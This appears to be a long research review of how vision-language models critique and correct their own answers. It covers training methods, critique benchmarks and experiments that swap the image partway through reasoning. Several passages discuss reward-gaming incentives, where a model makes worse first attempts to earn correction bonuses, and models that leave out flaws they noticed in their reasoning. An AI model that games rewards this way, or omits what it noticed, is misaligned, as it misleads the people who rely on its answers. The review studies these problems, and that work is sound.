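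Octopus averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks while generating eight responses per question. The strongest comparison was GSPO, a variant of GRPO, which averaged 66.6% with eight responses and 70.7% with 16. Each Octopus training step took 28% less time than a GSPO step with 16 responses.

| Version of Octopus | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.7 |
| Without the stage that trains only second attempts | 69.8 |
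| Randomly joined pairs | 68.6 |
| No joined pairs | 67.4 |
| SFT only | 63.4 |

Random joining scored 3.1 points lower than the full method, so the gain does not come only from having more training examples. But random joining also loses the balance between right and wrong endings, and the comparison does not separate the effect of losing that balance from the benefit of extra corrections.

The scores are for final answers, so they reflect better first attempts as well as any gain from the second. On MMStar, second attempts were more accurate than first attempts, and forcing further attempts raised accuracy again. Ding and colleagues show these gains in a graph but do not tabulate them or give fix and break rates for the trained model. Octopus's responses were only slightly longer than GSPO's, averaging 1,063 tokens (pieces of text) on MathVista compared with 1,041.

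Other researchers have dealt with the same incentive in different ways. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a VLM to write code that reproduces a chart and then improve it. Training begins by comparing several revisions of the same first draft, so a bad draft gives none of them an advantage. The best results came from rewarding only the final version, and first drafts improved as well. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which studies text-only models, reports that a reward for correction led a model to give worse first answers. The researchers check for this by comparing first-answer accuracy at the same point in training with and without the reward. If correction seems to improve while first answers get worse, the gain may be artificial.

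### VRRL

In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) trained models on two tasks where mistakes are visible. In one, the model has to give the pixel coordinates of an item in a table or chart. A program then marks the chosen point with a red dot and shows the model a close-up of the area. In the other, the model has to plan the shortest path through a maze that contains holes, and the program draws the planned path on the map. After seeing each picture, the model can revise its answer or stop.

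The program doesn't indicate whether the model was right, so this still counts as intrinsic self-correction. But the new picture makes checking much easier. A model that misreads a number in a bar chart normally has no comparable new picture to check its answer against.

#### Learning to recover without learning to fail

VRRL begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples that include wrong first guesses and their corrections. The model receives the wrong guesses as input but is not trained to produce them. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, using GRPO with two added techniques.

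Random turn masking addresses the same problem as Octopus's masking. When a response has several turns, each an attempt at the question, the method picks one at random and trains only on that turn and the ones after it. On average, turn t of T gets a weight of t/T. In a four-turn response, the first turn gets a quarter of the last turn's weight, so training on a successful correction does less to reinforce the earlier mistake.

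As a model improves, it makes fewer errors and has fewer chances to learn how to correct them. Tang and colleagues address this with buffered roll-in, which stores up to 500 unfinished attempts and starts about a third of training from one of them. Most of these attempts end in a wrong answer that the model failed to correct, but the researchers ensure that 30% end in a right answer so that the model also practises stopping when it should.

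They also give partial credit for moving closer to the right answer. In the pointing task, a correct first guess already earns the maximum reward, but the maze task adds a bonus for successful revision and a small penalty for each turn. Under the published formula, a model that solves the maze on its first attempt earns 1. One that starts with a useless path, replaces it with the best one and then stops earns 1.05 or 1.07, depending on the model. This leaves a small incentive to err first, even though Tang and colleagues reduced the bonus for one model to prevent such exploitation.

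The results do not clearly show that the models responded to it. First-answer accuracy can be calculated by subtracting the reported revision gain from final accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first-answer accuracy fell during reinforcement learning from about 81% to 78% on mazes of familiar sizes, but rose from 23% to 26% on larger ones. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it rose by about two points on familiar sizes and barely changed on larger mazes. Masking could also explain the one fall, because it gives first turns less training.

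#### Results on unfamiliar images

For the pointing task, Tang and colleagues trained the models only on finding row and column headers in small tables, then tested them on large tables, individual table cells, bar charts and scatter plots. The main comparison was a model trained with the same SFT followed by standard GRPO.

| Average accuracy on unfamiliar images (%) | Before training | SFT with corrections | Standard GRPO | VRRL |
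|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, pointing | 4.5 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pointing | 8.8 | 49.9 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, larger mazes | 1.4 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, larger mazes | 5.6 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 52.2 |

On familiar tables, VRRL and standard GRPO both scored above 99%, so the difference between them showed only on unfamiliar images. The researchers chose which version of each pointing model to test by its accuracy on a separate set of large tables, so large tables were not entirely unfamiliar. With large tables excluded, VRRL still leads, by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 7.6 for the larger.

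The maze results show most clearly what revision contributed. On larger mazes, it raised accuracy by 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 23.0 points for Qwen3-VL-4B. Both models made some successful revisions after SFT, but after standard GRPO they always stopped at their first path. GRPO had removed a useful skill, probably because the small training mazes rarely required revision.

Neither technique was enough alone. With the 3-billion-parameter model, random turn masking lowered average accuracy on the pointing task from 40.0% to 37.5%. Buffered roll-in raised it to 42.6%, but the model stopped revising its guesses. With both techniques, the model resumed revising and reached 43.4%. Adding the reward for getting closer raised accuracy to 45.7%.

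### How the methods compare

| Method | Labels used in training | Gain from the correction step | Break rate after training | Results outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Correction Learning | Known answers sort the pairs | Not measured | Not reported | First answers improved on three other benchmarks |
| Sherlock | 20,000 written solutions, then two rounds without labels | 1.3 points | Not reported | Not separated from familiar kinds of question |
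| Octopus | Known answers | Shown only in a graph | Not reported | Better than its baselines on two text-only tests |
| VRRL | Known coordinates and paths | 13.6 and 23.0 points on larger mazes | Not reported | Better on unfamiliar charts, tables and mazes |

Sherlock comes closest to working without labels, but it first needs supervised training to learn how to revise. The training rounds without labels improved its scores by about a point, which suggests that agreement between revisions is a useful signal, at least over two rounds.

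Results on unfamiliar data also differ in how directly they measure correction. Self-Correction Learning's gains are in first answers. Octopus's advantage on text-only questions shows that its training carried over to new material, but not whether it learned to re-examine an image. VRRL provides the most direct evidence of correction, because its largest gains came from revisions on mazes bigger than any it had trained on.

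None of the papers reports how often its trained model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The net gains still give a minimum for the share of wrong answers fixed, since even a model that changed no right answers would need that many fixes. Sherlock must have fixed at least 4% of its wrong answers on MathVista. On larger mazes, VRRL's minimum is 18% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 32% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Planning a path through a maze is hard for these models, but once a program has drawn the path, a collision with a hole is easy to see. This meets one of Kamoi and colleagues' conditions for successful self-correction, that checking should be much easier than answering. Most MathVista answers are not so easy to check, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily apply to open-ended questions about photographs.

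## Benchmarks that compare model critiques with human ones

Sherlock's and VRRL's results show how much accuracy a correction round adds, but not how well the model recognised its errors. Measuring that requires knowing which reasoning steps are wrong. For *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024; not the team that compared self-verification with voting) collected 1,645 answers from seven VLMs to questions from 18 datasets. Some questions test reasoning, such as maths and science problems, and others test perception, such as reading text or judging where objects are. Expert annotators marked each of the answers' 5,604 steps as right or wrong and explained the errors.

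The VLM receives the image, the question and one of these answers, and writes the same kind of critique. In a separate test, it corrects the answer after reading either the human critique or its own. Most of the answers came from other models, so VISCO mainly measures how well a VLM reviews other models' reasoning rather than its own.

### How VISCO scores critique and correction

The critique score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three F1 scores, for judging whole answers, judging single steps and explaining the errors. One low F1 score therefore pulls the critique score down. GPT-4o scored 63.0 on answers, 57.2 on steps and 39.8 on explanations, for a critique score of 52.4.

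In VISCO, 502 of the 1,645 answers are wrong, so random guessing would get an F1 score of 37.9 for judging answers. A critic that called every answer wrong would score 46.8, and 16 of the 24 VLMs on the leaderboard scored lower.

For correction, VISCO reports a "correction gain", which is the fix rate minus the break rate. This can be positive even when accuracy falls, because the fix rate is a share of the wrong answers and the break rate is a share of the right ones. If a model fixes 30% of the 502 wrong answers and breaks 20% of the 1,143 right ones, its correction gain is +10. But it has fixed about 151 answers and broken about 229, so accuracy falls from 69.5% to 64.7%.

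VISCO has about 2.3 right answers for every wrong one, so accuracy rises only if the fix rate is more than 2.3 times the break rate. Accuracy on this set therefore always falls when the correction gain is negative, and it can fall even when the gain is positive. GPT-4o's gain of 28.8 with its own critiques raises accuracy only if it broke fewer than about 23% of the right answers. For Qwen2-VL-7B, whose gain was 5.5, the limit is about 4%.

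### The results in 2024

| Model | Critique score | Correction gain with human critiques | Correction gain with own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 86.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3 | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 42.6 | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.4 | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 35.3 | 33.4 | −10.2 |
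| InternVL2-76B | 26.4 | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 11.4 | 34.8 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 7.5 | 2.3 | −17.9 |

Every model that attempted corrections did better with human critiques than with its own. When using their own critiques, nine of the 19 open-weight models changed a larger share of right answers to wrong than of wrong answers to right. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were often worse at critiquing than random guessing.

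The human score somewhat overstates how well people critique. It covers only 265 of the answers, and the annotator could see the correct answers, which explains the perfect 100 for judging whole answers. The human score for explanations was only 71.4, so even a good critic may word an error differently from the reference.

The same knowledge makes the human critiques unusually helpful. They reliably identify which answers need no change, much like the answer key that inflated early results on text. They can also supply facts that the model failed to get from the image, such as that the 2019 bar is at 60, not 40. When Wu, Ding and colleagues gave models less detailed versions as well, the more detailed critiques consistently led to better corrections.

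### Three ways critiques fail

Wu, Ding and colleagues identified three common failures. The earlier bar chart, with sales of 60 in 2019 and 70 in 2020, can illustrate all three. Suppose the chain of thought misreads the 2019 bar as 40, reads the 2020 bar correctly as 70, and concludes that sales rose by 30.

- **Missing errors of perception.** The critic checks that 70 minus 40 is 30 and approves the solution without noticing the misread bar.
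- **Reluctance to call a step wrong.** The critic remarks that the 2019 bar looks higher than 40, but still marks the step as correct.
- **Assuming that one error spoils every later step.** The critic catches the misread 2019 bar and then also rejects the reading of 70 for 2020, which is right and does not depend on the first reading.

The first two lead the critic to approve wrong reasoning, which lowers the fix rate. The third leads it to reject sound steps, which a model could then rewrite.

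Some of the scores clearly show that models seldom flag wrong answers. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an F1 of 14.5 for judging answers. This means it caught fewer than a tenth of the wrong answers, unless the answers it flagged were less likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

Some newer models share this weakness. Every chain of thought in the MMErroR benchmark by Shi and colleagues contains an error. Llama 4 Maverick correctly named the type of error in 39.5% of cases when told that there was one, but in only 18.1% when it could also answer that there was no error. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 59.3% to 50.4%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, one of the strongest closed models, fell by about 10 percentage points, compared with 5 or 6 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

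Models point out even fewer errors when nobody asks them to look for any. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave 14 VLMs flawed requests and checked whether they pointed out the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 40.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 37.4% and GPT-5.1 at 31.7%. Reasoning models often noted the request's flaw in their chain of thought but left it out of their answer. GPT-5.1 scored 87.5 out of 100 on requests it could not carry out, but 7.2 on requests with a contradictory premise. It may have left contradictions unmentioned because they did not stop it from producing an answer. These flaws were in the user's input rather than in the model's own reasoning, so the results are only loosely comparable to self-critique.

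### LookBack

LookBack, also from the VISCO paper, makes the critic return to the image for every claim. For each step, the model:

1. lists the separate pieces of information that need checking, and turns each one into a question
2. answers each question from the image
3. compares these answers with the step and writes its critique.

In the bar chart example, one question would be how high the 2019 bar is. If the model answers 60, it has a specific reason to reject the step. This directly addresses missed errors of perception. It may also help with the assumption that errors spread, because the model checks its reading of the 2020 bar separately.

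Wu, Ding and colleagues tested LookBack on four leading VLMs and found that it improved critique and correction by up to 13.5%. This fits the object-naming test, in which a narrow yes/no question worked better than a general request to review. LookBack also doesn't require anyone to outline the relevant part of the image. However, the same model answers the questions and writes the critique, so if it misjudges the height of the bar again, it will approve the wrong step with more confidence. The questions also add computation for every step. VISCO's chains of thought have at most five steps, so the longer reasoning of newer models would require more computation and create more chances for false alarms.

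### MMRefine and newer models

*MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) measures how far a model gets in correcting a solution. Four VLMs each solved 100 text-only and 100 visual maths problems, with no errors planted in their solutions. A model then reviews each of the 800 solutions and, if it finds an error, corrects that step and continues from there. If the solution was right, the review either approves it or raises a false alarm. If it was wrong, the review can miss the error, only detect it, detect it and correct the faulty step, or do both and reach a fully correct solution.

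| Model (%) | Wrong solutions detected | Faulty step corrected | Fully repaired | False alarms on right solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.3 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1 | 32.7 | 19.0 | 6.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 63.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 13.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 97.9 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 7.9 |

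The last two rows come from the MMRefine leaderboard, which added these 2025 models after the paper. Both models detected nearly every error but fully corrected only about half. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B flagged 64% of the wrong solutions but also 76% of the right ones, which shows why a benchmark needs to include both kinds.

MMRefine's summary measure, RefScore, is the share of wrong solutions fully repaired minus the share of right solutions falsely flagged as wrong. It has the same limitation as VISCO's correction gain. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost equal RefScores, 22.5 and 23.1. But if each reviewed 100 solutions, 80 of them right, then at the rates above GPT-4o would repair about 6 and raise about 5 false alarms, while Gemini would repair 9 and raise 18. If every false alarm spoiled the answer, Gemini would lose a net 9 answers and GPT-4o would about break even. The percentages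 imply that only 267 of MMRefine's 800 solutions were right, so false alarms do less harm there than they would on easier questions.

Paik and colleagues also had four models reconsider their own answers on other maths tests. On MathVista, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.7 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.2, while the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B fell by about a point. Reconsidering had better results on MATH-500, a text-only test, where the changes ranged from zero to a gain of 1.8 points. The difference between the two tests amounts to a handful of questions per model, but it is in the same direction for all four.

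Errors in reading images were also harder to repair than calculation errors. GPT-4o fully repaired 33% of calculation errors, 26% of visual perception errors and 12% of spatial reasoning errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro repaired 67%, 35% and 23%. Paik and colleagues found that some small models did better than these two on spatial errors, but the percentages imply a sample of about 26 such errors, of which Qwen2-VL-7B repaired nine and GPT-4o three.

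Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had their lowest RefScores when reviewing their own solutions. Claude scored 3.7 on its own and 19.7 on GPT-4o's. A benchmark built mostly from other models' answers may therefore overstate how well a model can correct itself. *RefineBench* (2025), which tests revision in text, noted that no multi-turn benchmark explicitly tested VLMs on refining their own responses.

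MMRefine uses GPT-4o to judge each review by comparing it with feedback from OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o agreed with human judges only 72% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, depends even more on model judges. It tests critiques of 4,471 responses across more than 500 tasks. The VLM o4-mini correctly judged whether a response was right in 90% of cases, compared with 86.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques that define a score of 8, the level meant to represent human quality, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 8.5 does not show that its critiques were better than a person's. GPT-4.1, which did the scoring, also tended to favour longer critiques. Scores fell when models had to say how to correct a flawed response, from 7.9 to 6.2 for o4-mini and from 7.5 to 6.0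 for GPT-4o.

### Critique or correction as the bottleneck

Wu, Ding and colleagues conclude that critique is the crucial bottleneck, since models correct well with human critiques and poorly with their own. The evidence is strong for GPT-4o and the other leading models of 2024. It is even clearer for InternVL2-76B, which judged answers no better than chance but had a correction gain of 72.7 with human critiques.

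The conclusion fits other open models less well. Qwen2-VL-72B wrote better critiques than InternVL2-76B but gained only 31.5 from human critiques, and DeepSeek-VL-7B gained almost nothing. Better critiques alone would not have made these models good at correction.

Shi and colleagues tested newer models by giving them increasing amounts of help with 200 questions:

| Help given (accuracy, %) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Llama 4 Maverick |
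|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 73.0 |
| With flawed reasoning | 82.5 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Faulty step marked | 84.0 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Type of error named | 90.5 | 89.5 | 84.5 | 76.5 |

In Li's experiment, hints about the error's location lowered the repair rate, but those hints were the models' own guesses. MMErroR gave models the correct location, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. Naming the type of error as well, for example as a misreading of the image, raised accuracy by another 6.5 points for Gemini and 7.5 for GPT-5.2, but by just 1 point for the weaker Llama 4 Maverick. The strongest models could use a good diagnosis that they did not reliably make themselves.

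In the Sherlock test, the reasoning models LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker gained nothing from critiques written by either of two models. This seems to contradict VISCO, but the simplest explanation is that the critiques were poor, since Ding and Zhang used no human ones. Zeng and colleagues later tested one of the two critics, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It judged responses correctly 78% of the time, but its written critiques scored 4.8, among the lowest of the models they tested. The Sherlock test compared one model's critiques with another's, so it cannot show that reasoning models would ignore good critiques.

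However, poor critiques do not fully explain these results. Following bad advice should have lowered the two models' accuracy, as it did for many of VISCO's open models, but their accuracy mostly changed little. Perhaps they largely solved the problem again and made little use of the critique. Critiques did affect LLaVA-CoT's base model, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, whose correction gain in VISCO was 34.8 with human critiques and −11.7 with its own. Training on worked solutions may have weakened this effect, since such examples give a model no practice in using feedback.

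Other training can strengthen a model's ability to use critiques. After Sherlock's training in correction, the quality of the critic did affect the result. VISCO similarly compares LLaVA-OneVision-72B with LLaVA-Critic-72B, a version of the same model trained to evaluate responses. With human critiques, the correction gain rose from 33.4 for the original to 58.9 for the trained version. With the models' own critiques, it rose from −10.2 to 15.4. The 7-billion-parameter versions showed no such benefit, even though training raised the critique score from 7.5 to 20.0. Critique quality and training both seem to matter, and size may limit what training can achieve. Giving VISCO's human critiques to LLaVA-CoT and its base model would separate these explanations better.

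On hard maths problems, models may be limited by their ability to correct errors rather than to detect them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet detected about 97% and 98% of MMRefine's errors but corrected the faulty step in only 60% and 65% of cases. These figures do not directly contradict VISCO's, because a reviewer can tell that a solution is wrong without knowing how to correct it, and VISCO's human critiques supply some of that knowledge.

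A critic may also do little for a strong model. *Keep the Image in Mind* (2026) tests a system in which several model-driven agents solve visual problems together, with and without a critic that reads only text. The critic raised accuracy from 36.8% to 48.8% when all the agents used a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 50.8% to 58.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With a stronger model, accuracy was 68.5% with the critic and 69.8% without it, and removing the critic cut token use by 60%.

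## Does a model that says it is checking the image look again?

The models that VISCO tested as critics often missed perception errors, and they improved when they had to check each claim against the image. Many VLMs write phrases such as "let me check the image again" as they reason. A model may be using the image again when it writes this, or it may only be repeating a pattern from its training text. The chain of thought doesn't show which, because the model can write "yes, the bar is at 40" either way.

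Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this by changing the image partway through an answer. (They are not the team behind MMErroR.)

### Swapping the image

In VisualSwap, a model first reasons about one image and reaches an answer. The researchers then replace the image with a similar one that has a different answer, add a phrase such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the end of the reasoning, and let the model continue.

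Suppose the first image is a bar chart with sales of 40 in 2019 and 70 in 2020, and the model concludes that sales rose by 30. In the replacement, the 2019 bar is at 60. A model that reads the chart again should change its answer to 10, while one that relies on its own text will repeat 30.

After the swap, the model processes the whole input again from the beginning, including the new image. Only the model's written reasoning remains from the first chart, so the input is the same as if the model had misread the second chart. The swap therefore plants an error. It has an advantage over the Sherlock test, where some of the errors contradicted other parts of the text. Here the model wrote the reasoning itself, and that reasoning may be consistent, so the model often has to use the image to find the mistake.

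The test set, VS-Bench, has 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro. In each pair, the replacement is the original benchmark image. Annotators made the other image by editing the original with Google's Nano Banana Pro, changing a detail that determines the answer and keeping the resolution the same. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the important difference every time.

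The models could also usually solve both versions. When they saw each image separately, with no earlier reasoning, their average accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points. So harder replacement images cannot explain a large fall in accuracy.

### Results for 15 models

Shi, Yang and colleagues tested open-weight models with about 7 to 235 billion parameters. Six came in two versions, an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length before answering.

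| Model (accuracy, baseline → after swap, %) | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 76.0 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 81.1 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 84.9 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 88.8 → 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 → 29.0 | 79.9 → 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4 → 21.4 | 69.8 → 27.4 |

All 15 models lost accuracy. Across the six pairs, the thinking version lost 1.6 to 2.7 times as many points as its counterpart. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, lost 48.3 points in its thinking version and 17.9 in its instruct version.

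Of the other three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 19.3 points, and the two reasoning models built on it lost more. OpenVLThinker lost 21.8 and VL-Rethinker, whose training included reflection data, lost 29.3. Learning to write reflections evidently did not make these models better at looking at the image again.

Among the thinking versions, larger models did no better. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 54.6 points of accuracy after the swap and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 39.4, though both ended at almost the same accuracy. Among the instruct versions of Qwen3-VL, the losses were similar at every size.

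The baselines may be slightly too high. The paper defines them as accuracy on the replacement images, but in its separate results for the two sets of images, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on the first set and 84.4% on the replacements. With a baseline of 84.4%, the model's accuracy would fall by about 50 points instead of 55, which does not change the conclusion.

Most of the errors after the swap were on questions that the model had answered correctly for the first image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking solved 675 of the 800 questions for that image, but got 447 of those wrong after the swap. Of the 125 questions it had answered wrongly from the start, it was still wrong on 80 after the swap, and on 72 of those it repeated the same mistake. A model that had misread the new image should have made new mistakes more often.

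The added phrase did not cause the failure. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking averaged 36.5% across ten wordings of the phrase, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The model also wrote its own reflective phrases in 97% of its responses, and swapping the image at one of these gave a similar result, 35.3%.

A more extreme version of the test replaced the image with one unrelated to the question. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking detected the change in only 35.6% of cases, as judged by another language model, so the failure does not depend on the images being hard to tell apart.

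### How closely the test resembles ordinary use

VisualSwap tests whether a model's check depends on the image, but it doesn't measure how many errors users would encounter. Images do not normally change in the middle of an answer, whereas VisualSwap puts outdated reasoning into every case. A loss of 55 points therefore does not mean that the model misses 55% of its everyday mistakes.

The planted errors also differ from natural ones. The models could usually read the replacement image correctly when they started afresh, so a proper second look would have been enough to correct the error. Natural errors could be harder to correct, because a model that has misread a faint or crowded chart may misread it again however carefully it checks. But a natural misreading may also leave signs of uncertainty in the reasoning, whereas the old reasoning in VisualSwap is a confident and often correct account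 of another image.

VisualSwap mostly measures the fix rate. Shi, Yang and colleagues do not report how often the same phrase makes a model abandon a right answer when the image stays the same. A model that always started again would do well on the test, but it could turn many right answers into wrong ones in ordinary use.

The main test did not include closed models, because their developers do not let outsiders insert text into an unfinished response. The results therefore do not show whether the strongest current systems have the same problem.

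### A request in a new turn

The models did much better when the request to check came from the user. The researchers ended the model's response after its original reasoning and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine". The input still included the new image and the old reasoning.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Baseline | Model's own phrase | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
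| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest thinking model recovered almost completely with a user's request. It could use the new image despite the old reasoning, but usually did not while continuing its own response. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the only closed model in the study, also did well with a user's request, scoring 86.1% against a baseline of 88.5%. Google provides only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the study used that in place of the full text.

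To find out why the request worked, they tried parts of it separately. Adding only the markers that separate one speaker's turn from another's gave Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking 37.9%. An official-looking warning about an image mismatch, placed within the model's own response, gave 47.8%. Neither came close to 85.4%, so the benefit seems to require both a new turn and a meaningful request. (Text-only models also treat the same claim differently depending on whose turn contains it.)

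A fixed request like this gives the model no information about whether its first answer was right, so it still counts as intrinsic self-correction. A developer could send one automatically after every answer. But in He and colleagues' tests, prompts asking a model to review its answer lowered accuracy in 70 of 72 cases. The two findings are compatible because a new turn can make a model more willing to change its answer, which can help when the draft is wrong but hurt when it is right.

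### Attention to the image

When a VLM writes a token, its attention weights determine how much each earlier part of the input contributes. Shi, Yang and colleagues measured attention to the image in 100 cases, averaged over the 100 tokens before and after either the model said it would check the image or a user asked it to. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own statement and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request.

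The paper calls the first increase negligible, but it is almost 80%. The model did look somewhat more at the image when it wrote that it was checking, but not enough to override the text.

Attention weights alone do not show what caused an answer, so the researchers also doubled the weights on the image in every layer while the model continued its response. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version. This is good evidence that weak attention contributes to the failure, but it does not fully explain it, because the thinking model still scored 13 points lower than it did with a user's request.

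Scores also fell as more of the earlier reasoning was kept. On the MathVista questions, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 93.5% with none of its old reasoning, 75.0% with the first quarter, 53.5% with half, 40.5% with three quarters and 29.5% with all of it. Keeping more of the text also keeps more of its false readings and conclusions, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

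### What models reuse instead

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by editing the old reasoning. They used the VS-Bench images with 16 open-weight models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. To make sure the model could solve the new version, they kept only the 4,159 cases in which it had answered both versions correctly, each on its own.

The researchers divided the old reasoning into factual content, the final answer and everything else. In the bar chart example, the factual content would include the reading of 40 for 2019 and the subtraction 70 − 40. The final answer would be the closing statement that sales rose by 30. They then removed one part at a time and let the model continue with the new image.

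| Old reasoning (average over 16 models, %) | Gave the new answer | Gave the old answer | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 14.3 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| Similar amount of other text removed | 15.8 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
| Factual content removed | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

(A few responses matched both answers, so the rows add up to slightly more than 100.)

Removing the factual content raised correct updating by 43.76 points more than removing other text. The effect was positive in all 16 models. When Fan and colleagues removed the factual content gradually, every model's preference moved steadily towards the new answer.

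They measured preference with

m = ℓ(new answer) − ℓ(old answer)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of an answer. Removing the factual content raised m by 2.07, which makes the new answer about eight times as likely relative to the old one, per token. Removing the final answer raised m by only 0.07, or about 8%. The models were therefore not just repeating the last number they had written. With the final answer gone, they could still take 40 and 70 from the text and calculate 30 again.

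The division is rough, though. A program counted a sentence as factual if it contained a number, an option letter, a visual term such as "bar" or a reasoning word such as "so" or "because". Almost every sentence in a maths solution could qualify, which may have left too little other text for a fair comparison. The factual content could also include earlier mentions of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the closing statement matters little, but it doesn't rule out that the answer has an influence when it appears throughout the reasoning.

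The order of the facts had a smaller effect. Reversing the order of the factual sentences raised correct updates by 5.8 points and reduced old answers by 7.6 points. A connected argument seems easier to reuse than the same facts out of order.

Fan and colleagues also tested natural errors, without swapping any images. They collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly and asked the models to reconsider, with or without the faulty reasoning in the input.

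| Wrong answers corrected (%) | With faulty reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 |

All four models corrected fewer errors when they could read their own faulty reasoning, and the thinking versions were again affected more. This is the best evidence that the problem VisualSwap reveals also occurs outside its artificial setting. But the test included no right answers, so it measured how often the models fixed wrong answers, not how often they would have spoiled right ones.

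The fix rates are also surprisingly high. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fixed 20.8% of its errors here, compared with only about 1.5% when "Wait" was added in the Octopus experiments. The two tests used different questions and prompts, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the model corrects itself in ordinary use.

Two of the findings differ from VisualSwap's. First, larger models updated more often. When the question came in a new turn, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct updated 44.9% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 60.0%. Second, a new turn helped less. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave the new answer in 22.6% of cases, compared with 67.5% in VisualSwap. But it gave the old answer in only 7.0%, so about 70% of its responses matched neither. The low score therefore mostly reflects responses that went wrong in some other way, or perhaps never reached an answer.

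### The pull that remains after a correct update

Suppose the model has noticed the new bar and changed its answer to 10, but its earlier reading of 40 is still in the text. Fan and colleagues tested whether the old reading continued to affect the model in 2,456 cases where it had updated correctly.

They removed the new supporting facts, such as the model's reading of 60, from its text but kept the new image and the old reasoning. When the model continued, it gave the old answer 69.0% of the time, up from 9.8% with the new facts intact. When they made the same cut in responses to the new image that had no old reasoning before them, the rate rose only from 1.3% to 7.2%. The old reasoning therefore accounted for about 53 percentage points of the rise.

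The image was still there, so the models could have read the bar again, but they often used the only reading left in the text. This suggests that the update depended heavily on the models having written down the new facts.

Without such a cut, the old answer seldom returned. When asked the question again, models that had updated gave the old answer only 1 point more often than models with no old reasoning. They had more trouble with new calculations, such as doubling the number, where they were 19 points less likely to get the right result than models without the old reasoning. But their errors rarely came from doubling the old number, and an unrelated earlier exchange also lowered accuracy by 6 points.

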